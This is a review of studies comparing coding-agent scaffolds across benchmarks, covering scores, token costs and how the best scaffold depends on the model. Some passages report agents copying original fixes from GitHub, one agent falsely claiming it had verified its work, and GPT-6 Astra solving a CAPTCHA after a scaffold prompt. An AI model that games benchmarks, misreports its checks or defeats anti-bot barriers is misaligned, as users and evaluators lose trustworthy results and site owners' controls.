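The most thorough comparison of finished products is *What Does a Harness Buy?*, by Yangze Liu and Zhongyi Han of Shandong University. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, and four also attempted another 447. The agents had no internet access. Liu and Han discarded earlier runs with web access because the agent had fetched the original fix from GitHub in 71% of the runs that used DeepSeek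 and Qwen models. They also repeated many of the model and scaffold combinations with nothing changed, a control that most scaffold studies lack.

The scores are from the larger set, averaged where a combination ran twice. The Opus row covers the 391 tasks that Opus completed in all three scaffolds.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.9% | 69.7% | 66.6% |
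| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |

Claude Code is the most elaborate of the three scaffolds and mini-SWE-agent the most minimal. Their average scores across the four models differ by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. For each individual model, the data rule out a gap of more than five points.

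OpenCode did clearly worse with Qwen3.8-27B, by eight to nine points. The likely cause is its limit of 32,000 tokens on a single reply. OpenCode ended 34 runs when the model hit that limit, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code cut off replies in 52 runs but prompted the model to continue. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though chance could explain the gain.

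*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports that the first version of the study tested five models and found only one clear effect on scores, which was that OpenCode did worse. Two models have been added since, and with one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode did better. It solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20.

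On those 45 tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. This is weak evidence that the scaffolds are equal, because a test with 45 tasks would detect a real gap of 13 points only about half the time. The larger set does rule out big differences.

Costs varied much more across scaffolds than scores did, but only for some models. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hardest tasks, the cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, so the extra spending bought at most a small improvement. With Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

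Part of a scaffold's token use is fixed text. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every model call, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Despite its short prompt, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because its record kept growing over 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code.

Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, which does not turn on extended reasoning by default. The model solved 34 of the 45 hardest tasks at $0.73 each. In the current release it solved 35 or 36 at $1.51 to $1.83 each, so more than doubling the cost may have added one or two solved tasks or made no difference.

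The result of Liu and Han's attempt at an equal-budget comparison depends on whether the budget is set in tokens or money. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. Liu and Han then rescored the runs, counting any that wrote more than about 7,900 tokens as a failure. Claude Code now scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. The model wrote more in mini-SWE-agent, and there was no limit during the runs for it to plan around. The scaffolds' costs on these tasks were within about 3% of one another, because most of the billed tokens are input, so a budget in yuan would have left their scores nearly tied.

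### How large are the cost differences?

Some published gaps are far larger than Liu and Han's. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks, with one 15-minute attempt at each task.

| Scaffold | Qwen: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
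|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

The scores differ by 0 to 8 points, which could be due to chance with 50 tasks. The token counts, including tokens spent on failed tasks, differ by a factor of about 40.

That factor is probably too high. Goose's total with Qwen is roughly 750 tokens per turn, but an agent normally uses thousands because it resends its instructions, tool descriptions and history each time. Goose reports its tokens differently from the other two, and Vats and Golev accept that this difference may explain part of the gap. OpenHands and OpenCode report tokens the same way, and the ratio between their totals is 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax, at identical scores.

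In other tests, costs differed by about two to five times. *HarnessTax* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, with three attempts at each task and 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Success rates barely changed, while costs calculated at a single set of prices differed by up to five times. In imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, the choice of scaffold and model could double the cost of a solved coding task, from $0.35 to $0.70.

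Spending more did not reliably improve results. In Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval*, the model Kimi K3 solved 20 of 30 tasks in Codex at a median cost of $3.47, and 19 in Claude Code at $18.34. Among successful runs alone, the medians were $0.12 and $0.29, so the gap depends heavily on whether failed runs are included. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of requests to change the same code. None of Codex, OpenHands and Pi completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent with any of the four models.

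Dollar costs are also hard to compare between scaffolds. Providers charge much less for input that they have recently processed and stored. According to Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, open-weight models in Claude Code often missed this discount when they ran through the reseller OpenRouter, which made them far more expensive than in Terminus-2. Missing usage records can also make cost comparisons unreliable. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, estimated that with Claude Opus 4.8, a neutral scaffold cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's own. But 58 runs left no usage records, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which scaffold their spending belonged to.

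### Extra checks on one repeated task

The same checks can be worthwhile with one model but not with another. In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, Naresh Jain (2026) had agents in Codex build the same web service ten times under each condition. Some runs had only a detailed written brief. The others also had formal specifications with examples, and tools for testing the service against them during the work. A run counted as a success only if the finished service passed 178 tests that the agent never saw.

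GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all ten runs both with and without the extra material, which raised its average cost from $0.41 to $2.68 and its time from 7 minutes to 20. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna succeeded in three of ten runs without the extra material and in all ten with it. A difference that large would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. With the extra material, Luna cost $0.27 per run, a third less than Sol without it.

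Luna used more tokens and time with the checks, but it also received more precise information than the brief alone provided. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), an AI agent's summary of the experiment, reports that Luna's rejected services still passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. They failed on details, such as how to reply to an order that had timed out, and the specifications included examples of such failures.

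Retries alone would have been a poor substitute for the checks. At a success rate of 30%, Luna would need nine independent attempts to have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Those nine attempts would cost less than one run with the checks only if each cost under about three cents. Someone would still have to identify the correct service. Jain's experiment covers one service at a low reasoning setting, so the exact savings may not apply elsewhere.

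Dan Luu found something similar with a stronger model. In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, agents had to write software for the Zstd compression format from its specification. At the medium reasoning setting, nearly every run was fully correct whichever testing method the prompt prescribed. On a harder task, implementing the email protocol IMAP, some prescribed methods did somewhat better than letting the model choose, but they also cost more.

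### Gains that extra computation cannot explain

Extra computation is enough to explain a scaffold's gain if a simpler scaffold catches up when given the same budget, as on HumanEval, but not if the better scaffold costs less to run. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored higher with the scaffold that cost less. The saving did not come from giving up early, since the better scaffold used 49% fewer tokens on games that both solved at the same reasoning setting, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Vats and Golev cite a similar case on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one scaffold with 3.9 million input tokens and 52.1% in another with 256.9 million, though differences in how tokens were counted may inflate that ratio.

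Many cases are less clear, because the better scaffold costs only a little more. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares its own scaffold, SPELL, with mini-SWE-agent, using GPT-5.4 and the same spending limit per task. On 80 terminal tasks, mini-SWE-agent solved 44 and SPELL 36, but mini-SWE-agent's total cost was 19.4% higher. The extra money would have paid for about 15 more attempts by SPELL. To match mini-SWE-agent, SPELL would have had to succeed in more than half of those attempts, all on tasks it had already failed, although it had solved only 45% of all the tasks the first time. Extra computation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. On SWE-bench Lite, the two scaffolds solved about the same number of tasks, and mini-SWE-agent cost 15.2% less.

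A scaffold can also make extra computation possible, as Lewis's did by shortening old results in a small context window. The version that kept the full record could not have used the extra tokens in the same run, but it could have used them in a new attempt. A comparison at equal computation would have to allow new attempts.

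## Does the best scaffold depend on the model?

The best scaffold often depends on the model. A scaffold that raises one model's score can lower another's, and in some tests the effect is large enough to change which model scores higher. Most of those tests are small and ran each task only once, so the evidence that scaffolds suit some models better than others is stronger than the evidence for any particular ranking.

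When the effect of changing the scaffold depends on the model, statisticians call it an interaction. Its size is the difference between the two models' changes in score. Suppose switching from scaffold A to scaffold B raises model X's score from 50% to 60%. If model Y also gains ten points, there is no interaction. If Y gains only two points, there is an interaction, but B is still the better choice for both models. If Y falls from 55% to 45%, the interaction is 20 points and A is the better choice for Y. The models' ranking also reverses, because Y leads by five points with A and X leads by 15 with B.

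Both kinds of interaction occur among coding scaffolds. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29 points lower with Codex than with mini-SWE-agent, while the other three models stayed within about five points of their mini-SWE-agent scores. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, OpenCode did worse than the other scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B but better with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

### Five models on Terminal-Bench 4

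In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. They ran five models in each of four scaffolds: OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, the minimal Pi, and a coding agent they built from the openJiuwen framework. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The benchmarks were TUA-Bench (120 general terminal tasks), ALE-CLI (99 professional tasks) and the 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that do not need a high-end GPU. They requested high reasoning effort in every scaffold and left most other settings at their defaults.

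These are the Terminal-Bench 4 scores:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Native scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | |

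Claude solved more tasks than GPT in OpenHands (36 to 31) but far fewer in Pi (19 to 38), so which model ranked first depended on the scaffold. Extra computation does not explain the pattern. GPT cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored lower. Claude scored worst in Pi, although it cost more there than in any other scaffold.

Each task counted once, and Li and colleagues did not measure how much scores vary between runs. A score near 50% on 63 tasks has a standard error of 6.3 points by Miller's formula, so two such scores can differ by about 17 points by chance. Claude's 27-point drop from OpenHands to Pi and GPT's 30-point lead in Pi are both larger than that. GPT's 11-point rise from OpenHands to Pi and Claude's eight-point lead in OpenHands could be due to chance. The data therefore show that the gap between the models depends on the scaffold, but they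 don't establish that Claude is the better model in OpenHands.

The interaction is 38 points, with a 95% interval from about 14 to 62. A task-by-task comparison would probably narrow that interval. But this is the largest of 60 such contrasts among the five models and the four scaffolds they all used, and the largest of many noisy results is usually partly due to chance.

Li and colleagues also report that the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another for four of the five models. This is weak evidence that the best scaffold depends on the task. If four scaffolds were equally good, the winner would still change at least once across three benchmarks by chance 15 times in 16. Some winners also led by very little. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's best scaffold on Terminal-Bench 4 solved six tasks and the next best solved five.

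Kimi K3 is the exception. It did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. Compared with the runner-up on each benchmark, openJiuwen scored higher on 55 tasks, lower on 27 and the same on 200, a split unlikely to arise by chance. Its lead may partly come from a reminder of the remaining time, which the team had added to openJiuwen on two of the benchmarks.

Models did not always score highest with their native scaffolds. Claude Code was Claude's best scaffold on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, but it trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never GPT's best scaffold, and scored 2.2 to 4.8 points below the best one. But comparing one scaffold with the best of four others puts it at a disadvantage, because the highest of four scores is probably due partly to luck. Compared with the average of the other four, Claude Code scored about five to eight points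 higher on every benchmark, and Codex was within two points.

### What happened in the runs

To find out why some pairings of model and scaffold worked better, Li and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task in different scaffolds. In ten pairs of runs on Terminal-Bench 4, they found 192 signs of failure that the model could have acted on, such as error messages and failed tests. The model responded to 180 of them without prompting from the scaffold. The difference between success and failure was usually whether the scaffold reported the problem in a form the model could use.

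Malformed tool calls are one example. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats a failing action several times. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi had repeatedly requested an edit without supplying the text to write. Only one of the 55 runs scored above zero. In one task, Kimi designed a repair but then sent the same incomplete edit four times, and OpenHands ended the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen. Kimi avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

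Another problem was that Pi's command line has no default timeout. Across two of the benchmarks, 34 runs ended with the model still waiting for a command that never finished. In one task, Kimi had to move text in an image with GIMP, an image editor, and in both Pi and openJiuwen it wrote a script that didn't quit GIMP. In Pi, the command hung until the run reached its 40-minute limit. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the missing instruction, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and passed. GPT has less need of a default timeout because it set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in Pi.

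Scaffolds also differ in how they handle a reply that reaches its maximum length. Pi ends the run, OpenHands continues, and openJiuwen prompts the model to carry on from its partial reasoning. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero.

These differences explain Kimi's results fairly well, though provider connection errors also cut off replies in 25 of its 62 Pi runs on Terminal-Bench 4. The differences do not obviously explain why Claude did so badly in Pi.

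A scaffold can prompt a model to check its work, but it can't ensure that the check is sound. Kimi failed 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in openJiuwen, and in 35 of them it ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. One task was to design a simple game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. Kimi compared frame 60 of its own model with frame 40 of the console's output, found no difference and declared success. When openJiuwen prompted it to check again, it repeated the flawed comparison. In DeepSeek Harness, Kimi fixed the defect and passed the task.

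A scaffold can also raise the score by encouraging behaviour that a user might not want. In openJiuwen, Pi and DeepSeek Harness, GPT-6 Astra ran into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and stopped to ask the user to complete it. In Pi and DeepSeek Harness, the run ended there and scored zero. openJiuwen sent a standard message telling the model to continue working, so it installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and completed the task.

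### Gaps of 34 to 48 points

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, measured the gaps of up to 48 points between SWE-agent and HAL Generalist on the 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini. Six of the results show how the gap varies by model:

| Model | SWE-agent | HAL Generalist | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% | 6% | 48 |
| o3 | 46% | 0% | 46 |
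| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 2% | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 42% | 12 |

In the original study, only OpenAI models lost 34 points or more when moved from SWE-agent to the generalist scaffold. The Claude models lost between 8 and 30, though Claude Sonnet 4.5, added to the leaderboard later, lost 34. o4-mini and Opus 4.1 tied in SWE-agent, but Opus 4.1 led by 36 points in the generalist scaffold.

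Part of the reason is that SWE-agent is built for coding and HAL Generalist is not. HAL Generalist has web search, a browser, a Python interpreter, a command line, a file editor and an image reader, and it gets only minimal instructions for each benchmark. It plans every four steps and can take up to 200 steps.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because a command line and a file editor are enough to fix at least some bugs. The OpenAI models could also use this scaffold for other work. On GAIA, the benchmark of research questions, o4-mini at low effort scored 58.2% in HAL Generalist and 47.9% in a scaffold built for research. Scores of 0% to 6% on bug fixing therefore suggest a specific fault, perhaps in how these models submitted their patches. The o3 run solved no tasks but cost $586, so the model was clearly running. Until someone finds the cause, these gaps are poor evidence of how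 much a typical change of scaffold matters.

Kapoor and colleagues' web-browsing results are better evidence that the best scaffold depends on the model, because both scaffolds were designed for web browsing. SeeAct works from screenshots, and Browser-Use controls the browser through automation software. On 300 tasks from Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 scored higher in SeeAct (42.3%) than in Browser-Use (32.0%), while Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher in Browser-Use (40.0%) than in SeeAct (36.7%). The choice of scaffold therefore also changed which model scored higher.

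Each lead is within or close to the range that chance could explain, but most other models from the same developers follow the same pattern. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored 10 to 13 points higher in SeeAct, and all four Claude configurations scored higher in Browser-Use. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, was an exception, scoring 6 points higher in Browser-Use.

### CORE-Bench: scaffold or grading?

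CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data. Its hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, has 45 tasks, in which the agent must install the software and work out how to run the code.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% on CORE-Bench with the benchmark's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then ran the model in Claude Code. Aigazine reports that it scored 78% there under automatic grading and 95% after human reviewers corrected the score. The leaderboard's team spent three days validating the result before declaring the benchmark solved, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

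On those figures, changing the scaffold added about 36 points under the same automatic grading, and correcting the grades added another 17. But this split isn't fair, because correcting CORE-Agent's grades might have raised its score too.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They found 15 CORE-Bench tasks with errors and 20 that agents could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from an existing file. They repaired or removed those tasks, added ten new ones and changed the grading, which could, for example, reject an exact answer because the answer key contained a rounded one. The revised benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks.

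| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Native scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

Opus 4.5's advantage in Claude Code over CORE-Agent shrank from 16 tasks out of 45 to three out of 39, and a three-task difference could easily be due to chance. Faulty tasks and grading therefore probably accounted for much of the original 36-point gap, though the exact share can't be calculated because the set of tasks changed. The model also ran with its reasoning mode on in Claude Code and off in CORE-Agent.

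On the corrected benchmark, the scaffold's effect still depends strongly on the model. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 solved every task, while GPT-5.4 solved about half. GPT-5.4 scored 44 points higher with Codex than with CORE-Agent at the same reasoning setting, far more than chance would explain.

The same scaffold fault can affect two models differently. In one task, CORE-Agent's links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. Opus 4.6 deleted the links, made new ones and completed the task. GPT-5.4 instead searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment.

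GPT-5.4 also took 56% of its answers in CORE-Agent from images of figures, compared with 1% in Codex, where it usually read the numbers from the program's output. Reading a figure worked well when the original code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned that code. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's deficit to these latter cases.

Before the corrections, the choice of scaffold changed which Claude model scored higher. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.1 scored 51.1%, nine points above the newer Opus 4.5. With Claude Code, it scored 42.2%, almost 36 points below Opus 4.5, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page. In *The Harness Moves the Score*, Donahue (2026) concludes from three other Claude models that Claude Code always beats CORE-Agent, but Opus 4.1 is a counterexample. All of these scores come from the faulty version of the benchmark,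 so they show how a ranking can mislead but are not evidence of how good the models are.

### Do different models favour the same scaffolds?

Korolev (2026), in *Fryday #8*, gives a second-hand account of an experiment with ten scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro. Scores ranged from 23.2% to 52.4% for GLM-5.2 and from 15.2% to 36.0% for the small model Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The rank correlation between the two models was −0.05, where 1 means they put the scaffolds in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite. A scaffold's rank with one model therefore gave almost no indication of its rank with the other.

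Ten scaffolds are too few to measure the correlation precisely. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.6, and random errors in the scores also tend to push a correlation towards zero.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* suggests instead that the best scaffold depends little on the model. In its first version, five scaffolds ranked in nearly the same order with GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6-flash (rank correlation 0.9). In the later version by Zheng and colleagues, Hermes led with all three models.

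The two results are compatible. A general weakness in a scaffold, such as nanobot's 30-turn limit, can lower every model's score, so scaffolds that differ mainly in such weaknesses will rank similarly whichever model runs in them. Once all the scaffolds work reasonably well, the ranking depends more on how well each scaffold suits the way a particular model tends to work.

Models also differ in how much the scaffold affects their scores. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four scaffolds on 67 multilingual office tasks, with partial credit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3 out of 100 in Claude Code and 69.8 in Codex. GLM-5.2 scored 85.5 and 88.7, so it trailed Opus 4.8 in Claude Code but beat it in Codex. The older GLM-5.1's scores stayed within one point of each other across all four scaffolds. Each figure is the best of three runs, which inflates the scores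 and makes small gaps unreliable, but luck is unlikely to explain Opus 4.8's 22.5-point drop.

### Training inside a scaffold

Developers train models on agent tasks with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success. The model attempts these tasks inside a scaffold, so it also learns that scaffold's tool names, edit format and error messages. Some of what it learns does not apply in a different scaffold.

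Some models show clear signs of such habits. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b calls tools from its training even when the prompt does not define any. The smallest Nemotron model in Fan and colleagues' experiment likewise kept calling tools that its scaffold no longer had. The newsletter writer msukhareva describes a developer who tried to reproduce a small Qwen model's documented score of 53.5% on SWE-bench Pro. The developer got about 28% with a bash-only scaffold and 50.7% after adding a search-and-replace editing tool. The model may have learned to edit with a similar tool, although the tool could also help a model that had never used one.

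Training experiments test the explanation more directly. Li and colleagues cite Polar, a system that applies reinforcement learning to a model inside existing scaffolds without modifying them. Training the same model raised its score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the model's own scaffold, and by 22.6 points in Codex. This difference would make sense if the model already knew Qwen Code's tools and had to learn Codex's. Part of it could also come from a lower starting score in Codex, which would leave more room for improvement.

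Li and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2026) in which models trained in a minimal scaffold did much worse when their tools changed. Training that accounted for the scaffold's design improved results on both familiar and new kinds of task. A developer could therefore reduce a model's dependence on one scaffold, perhaps by varying the tools during training.

Familiarity does not explain every good pairing of model and scaffold. Li and colleagues assembled their openJiuwen agent for the study, so Kimi K3 is very unlikely to have been trained in it, yet Kimi got its highest scores in it on all three benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra got its highest Terminal-Bench 4 score in Pi rather than Codex. openJiuwen caught mistakes that Kimi tended to make, and GPT made fewer of the mistakes that would have lowered its score in Pi.

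Some poor pairings of model and scaffold are therefore easy to fix without retraining the model, for example by adding a default time limit on commands or resuming replies that stopped too early. Li and colleagues suggest training for problems that such changes did not solve, such as Kimi choosing the wrong test to check its finished work. They have not tested whether that training would help.

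## Do scaffold gains shrink as models improve?

Elaborate scaffolds help strong models less with routine bug fixing than they once helped weaker ones. The evidence is mixed for long or unfamiliar tasks, and in one study only the newest models gained consistently from scaffolding.

Scaffold gains should shrink as models improve if the scaffold mainly makes up for what a model lacks, as SWE-agent's editor did for GPT-4 Turbo. They should persist if it mainly gives the model more to work with, because a stronger model can make better use of it. Sub-agents, for example, may help only a model strong enough to give them useful instructions. *Harness Engineering* frames the question as finding the simplest scaffold with which a given model reaches a given success rate on a given task. It calls the idea a hypothesis and does not measure it.

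To show that scaffold gains shrink as models improve, a study has to find a smaller gap between scaffolds with stronger models than with weaker ones on comparable tasks. Few studies test this, and a small gap with one strong model is not enough to show it.

### METR's time-horizon comparison

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It usually runs models in ReAct, the plain loop, or in Triframe, which compares several possible actions before each step. Sceptics suspected that this understated what models could do, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. So in February 2026 METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with earlier ones for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

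It compared the scaffolds using a bootstrap, which redraws the results at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the comparison each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the evidence favoured Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Claude Code might have needed more tokens than ReAct. Both had a budget of 8 million tokens per run, and Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by that point. When METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, the time horizon barely changed.

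Some failures came from using a product built for conversation in a test with no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs with an offer to do more, such as saving the changes to Git. In one task that allowed only a few queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of them in a script that didn't print the results. METR thinks that small changes, such as prompting the model not to give up early, could moderately improve both products. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, might do better in Codex, but METR doubts that using it would more than double the time horizon.

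The comparison is good evidence that these two products added little to a sound general-purpose scaffold. It is weaker evidence that an earlier advantage had faded, because METR also saw no major improvement when it tried Claude Code with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025.

### Native scaffolds against generic ones

Arjmandi compared model developers' own (native) scaffolds with a neutral one, deepagents, on 80 private tasks that models are unlikely to have memorised. Sixty-one tasks came from a company's own code and 19 from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. Each model attempted each task twice in each scaffold.

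| Model | Tasks | Native | Neutral | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 (−10.0 to 7.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Company code | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 (−17.2 to −0.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Contests | 84.2% | 60.5% | 23.7 (2.6 to 44.7) |
| GPT-5.5 | All | 55.6% | 54.4% | 1.25 (−4.4 to 6.9) |
| GPT-5.5 | Company code | 41.8% | 40.2% | 1.6 (−5.7 to 9.0) |
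| GPT-5.5 | Contests | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Neither model does clearly better overall in its native scaffold. Opus 4.8's average difference is near zero because it does worse on company code but much better on contest problems, so a different mix of tasks could have made one scaffold the clear winner. If the type of task made no difference, a contrast this strong would occur about three times in a thousand. But Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, so the contrast needs a fresh test.

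The tasks were also unusual, because Arjmandi deliberately included every one on which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had disagreed in a trial run. Those made up 30% of the final set, compared with 9% of the original pool. A 20-minute time limit may also have affected the result, since Opus 4.8 reached it in 32 of 160 runs with the neutral scaffold but in only one with the native scaffold.

The financial software company Ramp tested a wider range of models, each in its native scaffold and in a bash-only one. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared the change in each model's score with its rating on Artificial Analysis' general intelligence index. These are the three models that lost most without their native scaffold and the three that lost least, in order of that rating:

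| Model | Index | Native | Bash only | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |

Across all 13 models in the analysis, those with higher ratings tended to lose less. The rating accounts for about 30% of the variation in losses, and chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about 5% of the time. This suggests that intelligence matters, but something else must matter too, because Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same rating and very different losses.

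The developer could be part of the explanation. Both Claude models in the table did well with bash alone, while both OpenAI models lost almost ten points. The developers' native scaffolds also differ, so a large loss may mean that the native scaffold is good rather than that the model depends on it unusually heavily.

### Everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) tested 19 models in Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi on 100 everyday tasks. In a typical task, the agent must use a workspace full of messy and conflicting files to choose a restaurant that everyone can reach, afford and eat at. The agent passes only if it meets every criterion. Each model attempted each task nine times in each scaffold, three times at each of three reasoning settings.

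The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold shows no sign of shrinking as models improve. Among the 18 models tested in all five scaffolds, the median gap was 8.3 points. It was 9.6 points for the five highest-scoring models, 8.8 for the stronger nine, and 6.2 for the weaker nine. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 2.6 points among five equally good scaffolds, so most of these differences are real. Very weak models, such as GPT-6 Luna, which passed only 19% of its attempts on average, have less room to vary.

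Much of the spread in the strongest models' scores across scaffolds comes from running OpenAI models in Claude Code, where all five got their lowest scores. Without that scaffold, the spread falls from 9.9 points to 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and from 11.5 to 2.1 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which is about what chance would produce. More complex scaffolds didn't help in general, since the minimal Pi had the highest average score. A strong model can do badly in an unsuitable scaffold even when it has little to gain from an elaborate one.

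Some of the differences may reflect how agents report their work rather than how well they do it. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right venue, but 518 failed only because the answer didn't name the files the decision was based on. A scaffold that encourages short final answers would lose points on criteria like this.

### Do stronger models gain more on harder tasks?

Before running the GAIA experiment, Starace predicted that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffold. The three Claude models are the simplest test of this because they come from one family. The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst of three scaffolds. The first two results columns exclude runs that failed because of the connection fault.

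| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, faulty runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |

When faulty runs are excluded, the gap on the easier questions shrinks as the models get stronger, as Starace predicted. On the harder questions it stays large, and Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three models, has the largest gap. If faulty runs count as failures, Haiku has the largest gap on the harder questions, and Opus's gap on the easier ones rises to 13 points, so the gap there no longer shrinks steadily. It is safer to conclude that a strong model can still gain a lot on hard questions than that it gains the most.

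The cause of Opus's gain is uncertain too. Both planning scaffolds raised its chance of success over ReAct by about the same amount, although only one had a rater. Much of the gain may therefore come from the search tool they shared, which is part of the scaffold but not of its planning.

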